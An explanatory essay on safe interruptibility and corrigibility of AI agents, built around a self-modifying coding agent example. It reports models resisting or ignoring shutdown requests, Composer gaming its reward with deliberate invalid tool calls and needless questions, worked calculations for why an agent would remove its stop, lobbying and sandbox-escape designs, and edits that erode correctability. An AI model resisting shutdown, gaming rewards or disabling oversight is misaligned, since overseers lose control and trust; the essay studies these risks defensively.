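Suppose the coding agent can take a fix directly to a release checkpoint. Continuing from there gives a reward of 1 and halting gives 0, but an interruption forces the agent to halt half the time. It could instead disable the stop first, which takes extra work but guarantees a reward of 0.9. For simplicity, rewards are not discounted. Under either algorithm, the agent learns that continuing from the checkpoint is worth 1 and halting is worth 0, but the algorithms assign different values to reaching the checkpoint.

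| Algorithm | Value of the direct route | Value of disabling the stop first | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The better of 1 and 0, which is 1 | 0.9 | Leave the stop alone |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.9 | Disable the stop |
| Safe Sarsa | 1, once it has stopped exploring | 0.9 | Leave the stop alone |

Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa slightly to make Safe Sarsa, which draws a′ from the agent's own policy when it updates an estimate, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the strong version of the definition if there are finitely many situations, the agent can get from any one to any other, and it keeps exploring. Ordinary Sarsa does not meet even the weak version.

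The proof for Q-learning holds only if the agent's records show the interruption as a different action from the one it chose. Suppose the harness cuts the agent off after it chooses to continue, and the step is logged as "continued, earned 0". The agent then learns that continuing is worth only 0.5, and Q-learning leads it to disable the stop too. A company could therefore choose a safely interruptible algorithm and lose the benefit by logging interruptions incorrectly.

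### A result for very general agents

Q-learning and Sarsa are simple algorithms, and the proofs about them assume a fairly simple world. Some researchers had worried that a far more intelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces the reward it expects. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong considered an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It keeps a list of every such environment, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience, and occasionally explores at random.

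The original version of this agent explored so rarely that θₜ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t). After a million steps, it would still ignore 38% of presses. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, so θₜ could rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), and proved that the modified agent meets the weak version of the definition.

No computer could run this agent, but the result shows that intelligence and long-term planning don't by themselves make an agent avoid interruption. The result depends on the designers having built the agent to plan as if it will always carry out its own choices.

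### Several agents at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Although he has full control of his own car, he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so.

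Agents that adapt to each other may never settle on a best policy, so a definition based on one doesn't suit them. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead propose dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two requirements. The agents must keep exploring, and what an agent learns from a step must not depend on θₜ, given its situation, its action and all the agents' current estimates.

Q-learning agents that can see what all the others do meet this requirement, because an interruption changes which combination of actions occurs but not what each combination leads to. Independent learners, which see only their own actions, can fail to meet it. In one simple game, agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose B would normally choose 0, but the operator forces it to choose 1 in half the rounds. A's average reward for choosing 0 then falls from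 1 to 0.5, and A can't tell that interruptions are the reason.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and discarding those rounds before the agents learn. In the remaining rounds, A again gets the full reward of 1 for choosing 0. They prove that independent Q-learners then meet the requirement, although exploration remains a problem. Under one of the schedules they prove sufficient, each of ten agents would ignore 40% of stops after 10,000 visits to a situation. They expect faster schedules to work in practice, since operators rarely try to interrupt every agent at every step.

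Discarding interrupted experience works only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the action turns out. Suppose the coding agent makes 100 releases and engineers stop the 20 that start to go wrong. If the company discards those 20, the training data will contain 80 releases and no failures, and the agent will learn that releasing is always safe.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a related problem in a deployed coding agent. Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions, producing a new version as often as every five hours. The company originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

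Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. It would have kept making fewer edits if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. A safely interruptible agent must not learn to seek interruptions or to avoid them, and Composer's behaviour suggests that seeking them is a practical risk. If the company in the running example penalises bad changes but not unnecessary questions, its agent may learn to refer everything difficult to an engineer.

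### Tests in small simulated worlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested some of these predictions with agents that used neural networks. A gridworld is a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In the off-switch test, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point for every step. The shortest route passed through a cell that had a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ended. The agent could take a longer route to press a button that disabled this interruption.

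The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which extends Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But the researchers first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the agent carried out, not the one it proposed. The coding example had the same logging problem.

In another test, on self-modification, the agent got a reward of 50 for reaching some gold and an extra 5 if it drank whisky on the way. After drinking, it acted at random 90% of the time and took much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around it when the researchers gave it Sarsa's update rule.

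In both tests, this happens because Q-learning estimates what the agent could earn if it always carried out its best choice, so it ignores anything that prevents this, whether an operator's stop or the agent's own drunkenness. This is a serious drawback for an agent that can modify itself, because a learning rule that keeps the agent from learning to avoid the stop may also keep it from learning that a modification has made it erratic.

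*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found the same trade-off in four algorithms, using slightly simplified versions of both tests.

| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (draws the next action from the agent's own policy) | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (uses the action that actually happened) | Yes | No |
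| Evolution strategies (search for the policy with the highest total reward) | Yes | No |

The difference depends on whether an algorithm evaluates the actions that the agent chose or those that actually took place. Leike and colleagues had explained it by whether the algorithm was on-policy or off-policy, but Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation is wrong, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning.

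An agent can pass both tests if its designer records the operator's stop as an override, which the agent ignores when learning, and treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment, so the agent learns to avoid it. But the designer must decide in advance which changes to the agent's behaviour are legitimate interventions and which are damage. That is easy with one flask and one switch, but much harder for an agent that can edit its memory, tools and code.

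The last row of the table is especially relevant to self-modifying agents. A system that tries many versions of a harness and keeps the highest-scoring one resembles an evolution strategy, even if the underlying model never changes. If engineers interrupt some trial runs and the system scores those as failures, it will favour versions that finish before anyone can react. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue an interrupted run in simulation so that the agent learns how it would have ended, which could help.

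In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in its supervisor's simulation but exploited a flaw in the reward when it was outside the simulation. The supervisor consistently caught the Q-learning agents, which earned less reward but made the flaw obvious. So simulating interrupted runs is most useful if the agent being trained can't tell that it is in a simulation.

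### How far the theory applies to language models

Developers often train language-model agents on-policy. Cursor, for example, keeps Composer's training data fully or almost fully on-policy because older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing behaviours too far. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms that adjust a policy directly, as many language-model methods do, could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues say that such methods are not safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. A2C, one of these methods, learned to press the button. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible therefore offers little reassurance about a coding agent trained on-policy.

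An agent may also learn from interruptions while its weights stay fixed. After several stopped releases, the coding agent might write in its memory, "Daytime releases often fail to complete; schedule them after 6 p.m." This note would have the same effect as the biased training, even though it doesn't mention avoiding anyone and might be accurate. A safely interruptible training algorithm wouldn't prevent it, so the gate for memory notes would have to check for such notes separately.

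A language model can also reason about a stop it has never experienced. For example, a coding agent can read in its instructions that engineers may stop it, and take that into account in its first session. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the theory only changes what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it can't help with an agent that foresees one. This is a good objection to relying on Q-learning's update rule, but it doesn't apply to all of the 2016 results. The ideal agent plans ahead and is still safely interruptible, because it plans as if it will always carry out its own choices. The objection is much stronger for language models, since nobody has built that assumption into them.

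The theorems also assume that the learning rule stays fixed, which is a poor assumption for an agent that can edit its own training code. Changing one line so that the log records the proposed action instead of the executed one could turn an agent that ignores interruptions into one that avoids them. The agent might make that change just to tidy up the code. The learning rule and the records it uses should therefore be in the protected core. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would have no reason to keep such code, which raises the wider question of whether agents preserve their goals when they modify themselves.

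Even an agent that doesn't learn to avoid interruptions may handle them badly. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones controlled by neural networks with memory. When a supervisor took over temporarily, the memory held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision rose after the drone regained control. Three redesigned networks performed better with interruptions, and no worse without them. A coding agent's conversation history may have a similar weakness, since it could become outdated if an engineer changed files during a pause without the agent's knowledge.

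Some recent work uses "interruptible" for other abilities. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) measures how well web agents adapt when a user changes the task halfway through, and *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) measures how well models answer when someone cuts off or hurries their reasoning. An agent could score well on both tests and still learn to avoid being stopped.

### How current models respond to a stop

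Schlatter (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attribute this kind of result to ambiguous instructions. They eliminated the behaviour in their tests by making the instructions clearer, but they don't claim the same wording would work everywhere. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that once the instructions asked models to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models.

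*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether agents stop when asked. The researchers took records of coding work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and asked seven recent models to continue from there. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that its operator sent the request. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on one set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

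In 60.8% of the failures in the developer sessions, the agent verified the signature on the request and carried on anyway. The agents often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. When one request said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately, the model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such explanations don't prove what caused the behaviour, but they fit Yudkowsky's objection. An agent can treat a stop as an obstacle to its task without having learned to avoid being stopped.

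Failure rates were much higher in an earlier set of runs without the signature. On the harder benchmark, Qwen's was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23.0% instead of zero. The models that obeyed most readily were also easy to stop with a false request. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials where the researchers had planted the request in a file or query result, while Qwen never did. An operator should therefore give agents a way to verify a stop request, and keep a way to stop them from outside if they don't comply.

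These trials recorded a model's response to one request and allowed no further work on the task. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent would get a perfect score if it prevented its operator from ever asking it to stop.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, try to remove an agent's reason for avoiding a stop. They train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. If this works, an agent has nothing to gain from running longer, even when it can foresee the stop. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the researchers then gave two language models the chance to give something up in order to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model, and from 0.42 to 0.23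 for a Llama model. This is progress, but an operator couldn't rely on an agent that still interferes about a quarter of the time.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or two if it presses a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects two. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5 coins. The loss grows if the longer run offers more. The summary reports that the trained gridworld agents were 11% and 18% more useful than ordinary ones, but these figures don't address the objection, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run with the best possible run of the same length. The loss may be acceptable for a coding agent whose operator decides how long it runs, since the agent has few good reasons to extend its own session.

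None of these studies tests whether a language model trained on its own interruptions starts to avoid them. The company could test this on a small scale by fine-tuning two copies of its model on the same tasks, interrupting one at random, and comparing how often each schedules releases for the night, rushes to finish or asks unnecessary questions. In the meantime, it could leave out of the training data any runs that engineers stopped for unrelated reasons, such as maintenance. When engineers stop a run because it is going wrong, the company could finish it in a sandbox and train on the result, so that the agent learns from the bad release and not from the stop.

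## Does willingness to be stopped survive self-modification?

Training can make an agent more willing to be stopped, but an agent that edits itself may later undo that training. For example, the coding agent might stop whenever it is told to today, but later fine-tune itself on months of work in which only finished fixes counted as successes. The new version might be less willing to stop, even though neither the company nor the agent intended this.

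### Five conditions, including one for successors

The standard definition of corrigibility comes from a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates its five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's goals should:

1. give it a reason to shut down when someone presses the button
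2. give it no reason to prevent people from pressing the button
3. give it no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it
4. give it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too
5. otherwise lead it to do its normal job

The fourth condition matters most for self-modification, because each accepted change creates a successor. If each of 100 changes had an independent 1% chance of removing the agent's willingness to be stopped, the chance of losing it at some point would be 63%.

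Corrigibility also requires more than obeying a shutdown button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, notes that a corrigible agent lets people modify it, repairs the button if it breaks, and continues to do both as it modifies itself. If the coding agent discovers that the company's stop program has crashed, it should at least tell an engineer.

Soares and colleagues proved that none of the designs they considered met the fourth condition, and they described the problem as wide open.

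### Why an agent might remove its stop

Suppose the coding agent's only goal is to fix as many bugs as possible this week. It expects to fix 100, but there is a 20% chance that engineers will stop it halfway. If it leaves the stop alone, it will fix an average of

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90

bugs. If removing the stop takes as long as two fixes, it can fix 98. An agent that simply maximises fixes would remove the stop, without any fear of shutdown or dislike of its operator.

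The same logic gives the agent a reason to protect its goals. If the company retrained it to fix fewer bugs more carefully, the agent would score worse by its current standard. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-preservation, goal preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources as aims that would help an agent achieve almost any other goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

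Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several goals might leave its stop mechanism in place for similar reasons.

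The bug-fixing example shows how much this depends on the strength of the other goals. Suppose the agent also cares about respecting the engineers' control, and counts removing the stop as a loss equal to ten fixes. Removing the stop is then worth 88 and keeping it is worth 90, so the agent keeps it. But if the chance of a stop rises to 50%, keeping it is worth only 75, and the agent removes it. A weak preference for accepting control may therefore fail just when the engineers are most likely to intervene.

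In his other 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that a request to stop can change what an agent believes, because if an engineer urgently asks it to stop, continuing is probably more harmful than the agent thought. This gives the agent a reason to stop only if it cares about the harm. The robot in the off-switch game defers to a human for the same reason.

Thorstad also criticises a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however it scores new situations. For each function that favours shutting down in a new situation, there may be many that favour continuing, so the agent will probably continue. Thorstad replies that models learn general concepts. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. This is a good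 objection to treating all the functions as equally likely, but it is less reassuring about requests to stop a self-modification, which are probably rare in training data.

A similar disagreement concerns goals chosen at random. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask whether agents with random desires would converge on the same means. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. *The Veto Variable* argues that a general tendency isn't needed once the goal is known, because if achieving it takes time, an early shutdown must make success less likely. That is true of the agent with a week of bugs to fix, but it doesn't settle what an agent would do if it also had other goals.

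Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. He expects both his opponents and his allies to accept that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations, and that possibility is already a good reason to keep the stop mechanism outside the agent. In a September 2026 study of 17 models, reported by Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

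### Judging a change by present or future goals

An agent that can rewrite its goals also needs some way to judge the rewrite. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed this in a 2016 paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Let xₖ be the outcome at step k, u₀ the utility function that expresses the agent's present goals, and uₖ the one it will have at step k. An agent that judges by its present goals values a plan at

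u₀(x₁) + γu₀(x₂) + γ²u₀(x₃) + …

where γ is the discount factor from the previous section. An agent that judges by its future goals uses

u₁(x₁) + γu₂(x₂) + γ²u₃(x₃) + …

Suppose the coding agent fixes ten bugs a day and gets one point for each. It considers replacing its scoring rule with one that awards 1,000 points a day whatever it does. Ignoring discounting, the old rule would give it 300 points over 30 days. Judged by the agent's present goals, the change is much worse than keeping the old rule, because the new version would have no reason to fix anything and might score 0 under that rule. The change is worth 30,000 points if the agent judges it by its future goals instead.

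Everitt and colleagues show that an agent of the first kind preserves its goals if it correctly predicts the effects of each change and already acts optimally. They also describe an agent that judges by its present goals but doesn't realise that changing those goals will change its behaviour, so it may accept a harmful change. These three ways of judging a change have different implications for stopping the agent.

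| How the agent judges a change | What happens to its goals | What happens to its willingness to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goals, foreseeing the effects | It preserves them | It keeps the willingness if it already has it, and may resist acquiring it if it doesn't |
| By its future goals | It may replace them with goals that are easier to satisfy | It may discard the willingness, then resist a stop that would end its easy rewards |
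| By its present goals, without foreseeing the effects | It may change them by accident | It may lose the willingness without noticing |

Goal preservation helps only if the goals are right to begin with. If the company gives the agent a lasting commitment to accept correction, the agent has a reason to protect that commitment when it edits itself, but it has the same reason to protect any mistake the company made in its goals. The commitment also has to cover successors, because an agent that cares only about halting its own process could fully meet that goal while building a helper that ignores stops.

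The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. This seems right about the concept of rationality, but it doesn't refute the 2016 result, which concerns agents built to score plans in a particular way. Whether an agent protects its goals depends on whether its designers built or trained it to do so.

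*AGI Safety Literature Review* notes an exception when other agents respond to an agent's goals. If the company gave more access only to agents that could show they were willing to be stopped, an agent might benefit from changing its goals so that it was willing. But this would work only if the company could check the change, since otherwise the agent could get the same access by pretending.

The theory fits language models poorly, because nobody writes down their utility functions. When the coding agent fine-tunes itself on merged fixes, it may have no explicit goal to compare with the new one, and it can't predict everything the training will change. This makes it most like the agent in the last row of the table.

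### Removing the reason to resist

One way to prevent an agent from resisting a stop, called utility indifference, is to compensate it so that it does equally well whether or not the stop happens. Holtman illustrates this with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. Eventually the public decides to end petrol car production and presses a button, after which each petrol car is worth −2 points.

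The agent obeyed the button and switched to electric cars, but first it gave up one petrol car per step to lobby for a delay. It gained 10 points for each step of delay and lost 2 for each step of lobbying. When one step of lobbying could delay the button by two steps, the public never got to press it during the factory's life. The agent met the first condition for corrigibility and failed the second.

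Holtman then changed the value of an electric car after the button press. At 1.5 points, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2.5 points, it lobbied for an earlier one. At exactly 2 points, it had nothing to gain either way and stopped lobbying. Designers would struggle to choose such an exact value in advance, but Stuart Armstrong's solution was to have the agent calculate it when someone presses the button. In general, the compensating term is

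C = E[normal utility if nobody presses] − E[shutdown utility if someone presses]

where E again means an average. For the coding agent, an uninterrupted week is worth 100 fixes and an interrupted one 50, so C is 50. With this compensation, leaving the stop alone is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (50 + 50) = 100

which beats the 98 from removing it.

But like the safely interruptible robot in the previous section, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the stop working. Suppose a rewrite of its harness would save enough time for one more fix but would also delete the code that receives stop commands. The rewrite would be worth 101, so the agent would accept it. Ordinary improvements could therefore remove the stop as a side effect, which is why indifference fails the condition about successors.

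Holtman's own design is a safety layer that modifies the utility function of any agent that maximises utility. He proves that agents with this layer meet all five conditions, including the one about successors, in a large class of simulated worlds. Unlike agents that use utility indifference, they also have an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer.

The proof covers only worlds that Holtman calls non-hostile. In a hostile world, something may be strong enough to break the layer, and he leaves open how to make an agent fail safely after a successful attack. The simulated agent also predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of its world, so it never damages the layer through ignorance, as a real coding agent could. Holtman adds that people may discover a flaw in the agent's goals only through an accident they don't survive, so the layer can't replace careful design of those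 goals. He later found a case in which an agent met all the formal conditions but was still less corrigible than people would want.

He also warns that an agent that learns from human feedback may have an incentive to manipulate people into giving it feedback that removes obstacles to a higher score. The danger is greatest when one correction can change how willing the agent is to accept the next. A note in the coding agent's memory that read "Ignore stop requests during releases; they are usually mistakes" would make the agent less willing to accept later corrections, even if an engineer had suggested the note.

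Thornley takes a different approach, based on what an agent prefers. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. He proves three theorems, which roughly state:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
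- A more patient agent will pay more now to influence a later press.

For example, suppose that an agent would lose 100 points if it were stopped ten steps from now, and that it can reduce the chance of being stopped from 20% to 5%. That reduction is worth about 5 points today with a discount factor of 0.9, and nearly 14 with 0.99. A higher discount factor helps an agent pursue long projects, but it also gives the agent more reason to resist being stopped.

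Each theorem has conditions, so a designer can look for one that a safe and useful agent could violate. Thornley says a quick look reveals no obvious candidate. His later work with colleagues drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. An agent has a preferential gap between two outcomes if it prefers neither and a small improvement to one doesn't change that. For example, a person might have no preference between careers as a doctor and a musician, even if one of them paid an extra £100 a year, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would then prefer the one with the extra pay.

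The training by Cullen and colleagues, described in the previous section, is meant to create such gaps between short and long runs. Unlike the compensation in the car factory, it doesn't depend on finding an exact value.

But Thornley says that being easy to shut down is narrower than being corrigible, and the difference matters when an agent edits itself. Suppose a rewrite would help the agent fix more bugs in a run of any length, but would also make the new version prefer longer runs. An agent that compares only runs of equal length could approve the rewrite, because it looks better at every length. The new version would then lack the preferential gap between runs of different lengths. To prevent this, the agent would need a reason to keep the gap in its successors, or a gate would have to check that the new version still has it.

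### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers the more unusual idea of giving an agent the primary goal of being shut down. The agent normally can't shut itself down, so it works on a secondary goal, such as helping people. If it becomes dangerously capable, it can reach its off switch and shuts itself down. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have made a similar proposal.

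This deliberately breaks the third condition for corrigibility, because the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. Conitzer's design puts the agent inside two sandboxes. The inner one is just weak enough that an agent with a dangerous ability could escape it and reach the off switch immediately outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. If unrestricted web access would be dangerous, for example, the designers could create a public web page that shuts the agent down whenever anyone visits it. An agent that gained web access could then achieve its main goal at once, and would have no reason to use the access for anything else.

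The company could apply the same idea to self-modification by putting an off switch in the protected core. If the coding agent became able to edit its own permissions, it could press the switch instead of raising its spending limit.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the method would prevent dangerous systems from being built, but it needs four assumptions:

- Designers have anticipated every dangerous ability and provided an easier way to reach the switch.
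- They test an agent that can reach the switch before they build one with a dangerous ability.
- That agent immediately chooses to shut down.
- People then stop building more capable agents.

Self-modification makes the second assumption especially doubtful. If the coding agent installs several improvements overnight, it could go from harmless to dangerous without anyone testing the versions in between. A gate that limits each change and requires a test afterwards would help.

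The third assumption can fail if the agent finds a destructive way to shut down, or first creates other agents to make sure it stays off. It might also postpone shutdown because earlier training taught it to finish every task. The fourth depends on people, because if an agent kept shutting itself down in the middle of profitable work, its operator might strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stopped. Conitzer also describes a more awkward case in which people come to depend on a powerful agent for years before it finds its switch. He presents the method as one safeguard among several, which seems right given how many assumptions it relies on.

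### Putting safety ahead of the task

Instead of balancing a stop against the task, designers can try to make safety always come first. In 2023, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt set out three conditions, known together as shutdown instructability, that guarantee people won't be worse off on average for using an agent. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, summarises them:

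- Obedience: when the human tells the agent to shut down, it does.
- Vigilance: the human gives that instruction whenever continuing is worse on average than stopping, given what the human knows.
- Caution: shutting down immediately does no harm on average.

The guarantee follows because a vigilant human lets the agent continue only when that is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is harmless. But these conditions are hard to meet, especially vigilance, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In the earlier worked example (a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −20), reviewers who approved every good change and refused only 13.6% of the bad ones would average −0.9, even with a perfectly obedient agent. Caution would fail if the agent were halfway through moving customer records, because stopping there does damage.

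The conditions also describe one particular agent and human. After a self-modification, the company would have to establish that the new version is obedient and that the reviewer still understands it well enough to be vigilant.

Nayebi's design gives an agent five separate values, in this order of importance:

1. deference, which means waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch as usable as it would be if the agent did nothing
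3. telling the truth
4. avoiding side effects, especially ones that permanently remove options
5. doing the task

The agent adds up its scores on all five, but each safety value has enough weight that the task can't outweigh it. Suppose task scores range from −10 to 10, and the smallest side effect that counts measures 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weights of 80, 50, 42, 41 and 1 would satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The smallest side effect would then lower the total by 41 × 0.5 = 20.5 points, while the task could change it by at most 20.

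The separate values are a response to a proof that no ordinary reward function can satisfy all five conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. These environments include an off switch, harmful outcomes that the reward function scores as good, and an action that replaces all later rewards with a very high constant. This action resembles the coding agent's option to award itself 1,000 points a day.

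Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the agent's best strategy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid side effects. This holds even if the human knows less than the agent or sometimes makes mistakes. The agent would remain corrigible with a careless reviewer, but the outcome could still be bad, and Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people guarantees the other. If the agent always waited, engineers would also have to spend 167 hours a day reviewing the 1,000 daily proposals in the earlier example.

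The guarantee for longer runs, in Nayebi's 2026 version, is much weaker. It allows for errors in learning the values and in planning, but it requires the margin by which each safety value outweighs the others to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ / (1 − γ)

Here α₁ to α₅ are the five weights, B is the largest possible task score and γ is the discount factor. The margin for side effects can't be larger than α₄, but the other conditions make the sum in brackets larger than 4.5α₄. Both can hold only if γ / (1 − γ) is less than 1/9, so γ must be below 0.1. Such an agent would value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one, which would make it nearly useless for work that takes many steps.

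The upper bound on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra round. A bound of one in a million for one round exceeds 100% by the seventh, so it no longer guarantees anything. The single-decision proof is therefore more useful, and the theorem for longer runs doesn't yet justify confidence in an agent that works for hours.

Nayebi defines the action of creating a successor so that the successor inherits the five values. The design also treats a change to the agent's own values as a side effect to avoid. This is a sensible specification, but the company would still need software that copies the values into each new version and prevents edits to them. With a language model, it isn't clear what copying a value exactly would mean, since fine-tuning can change behaviour throughout the model.

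Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites the agent's values. He proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. But checking an agent for violations over a limited number of steps is feasible.

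An operator can still use a gate despite this result, because the gate doesn't have to classify every possible agent correctly. It can refuse any change it can't verify, though this means refusing some safe ones. A pass would cover only the steps that were checked, so the operator would need to repeat the check as the agent kept running and changing.

The 2025 version called the framework implementable. The 2026 version says it isn't a turnkey solution for current language models and that researchers still need methods for learning the five values. The later description is fairer, because a proof about an agent with known values doesn't show how to give those values to a model.

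### When correction no longer teaches

An agent could stop whenever it is told to and still become very hard to fix. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues that an agent may edit itself until human feedback no longer changes it in a useful way. This can happen even if the agent is still willing to be corrected, because it may have lost the ability to learn from what people tell it. The paper calls an agent teachable if it can still learn from new human information after any sequence of permitted self-modifications.

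It divides a self-modifying learner into five parts. For each part, the table gives a plausible change to the coding agent that could improve its results while making it harder to correct.

| Part of the learner | What it determines | A change that could weaken correction |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Which ideas the agent can express | Compressing the model until it can't tell an unreliable test from a rare bug |
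| Update rule | How strongly new evidence changes the agent | Giving engineers' comments less weight than finished fixes during fine-tuning |
| Decisions about self-edits | Which changes the agent accepts | Rejecting any edit that lowers short-term performance |
| Memory and internal state | What information persists | Loading only the 50 newest notes, so that older corrections drop out |
| Reward | What counts as success | Counting a test as passed if it passes on any attempt |

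According to the paper, current safety methods focus on reward and memory, but control over the other three parts is enough to make those methods unreliable. Suppose the coding agent learns from both finished fixes and engineers' corrections, and each self-edit halves the weight on corrections. After ten edits, a correction would have about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent would still process every comment and might keep getting better at fixing bugs, so engineers would see nothing wrong.

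An agent can also learn too narrow a lesson from feedback. If engineers tell it not to rerun failed payments tests, it may learn that rule but keep rerunning failed login tests. As the agent becomes more complex, people may need more examples to teach it the general lesson, but a company can give only a limited number of corrections.

The evidence for this is much weaker than the argument. In a small experiment, researchers trained one classifier for a limited time and let another continue. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training error was nearly twice as large for the classifier that trained longer (0.058 versus 0.030). When both received the same correction, that classifier gained 11.8% less, but both gains were tiny (0.0044 versus 0.0050), and the reported variation was several times larger than the difference between them. Neither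 classifier modified itself. The paper describes the experiment as a toy example, and it shows at most that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in how well they learn from correction.

The general mechanism has better support. Continual learning researchers have found that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience, which they call loss of plasticity. The new claim is that an agent might choose changes that cause this loss because they improve its short-term results. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a deployed agent.

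The gate already tests whether a change improves performance. The paper recommends that the operator also test whether the new version can still learn. The company could give the old and new versions of its coding agent the same ten corrections about payments tests, then see how well each applied the lesson to login tests. If the new version scored below a set minimum, the gate would reject it. The company could also reserve part of the model for human corrections, so that ordinary training couldn't use up that capacity. Both measures reduce performance somewhat, and both belong in the protected core.

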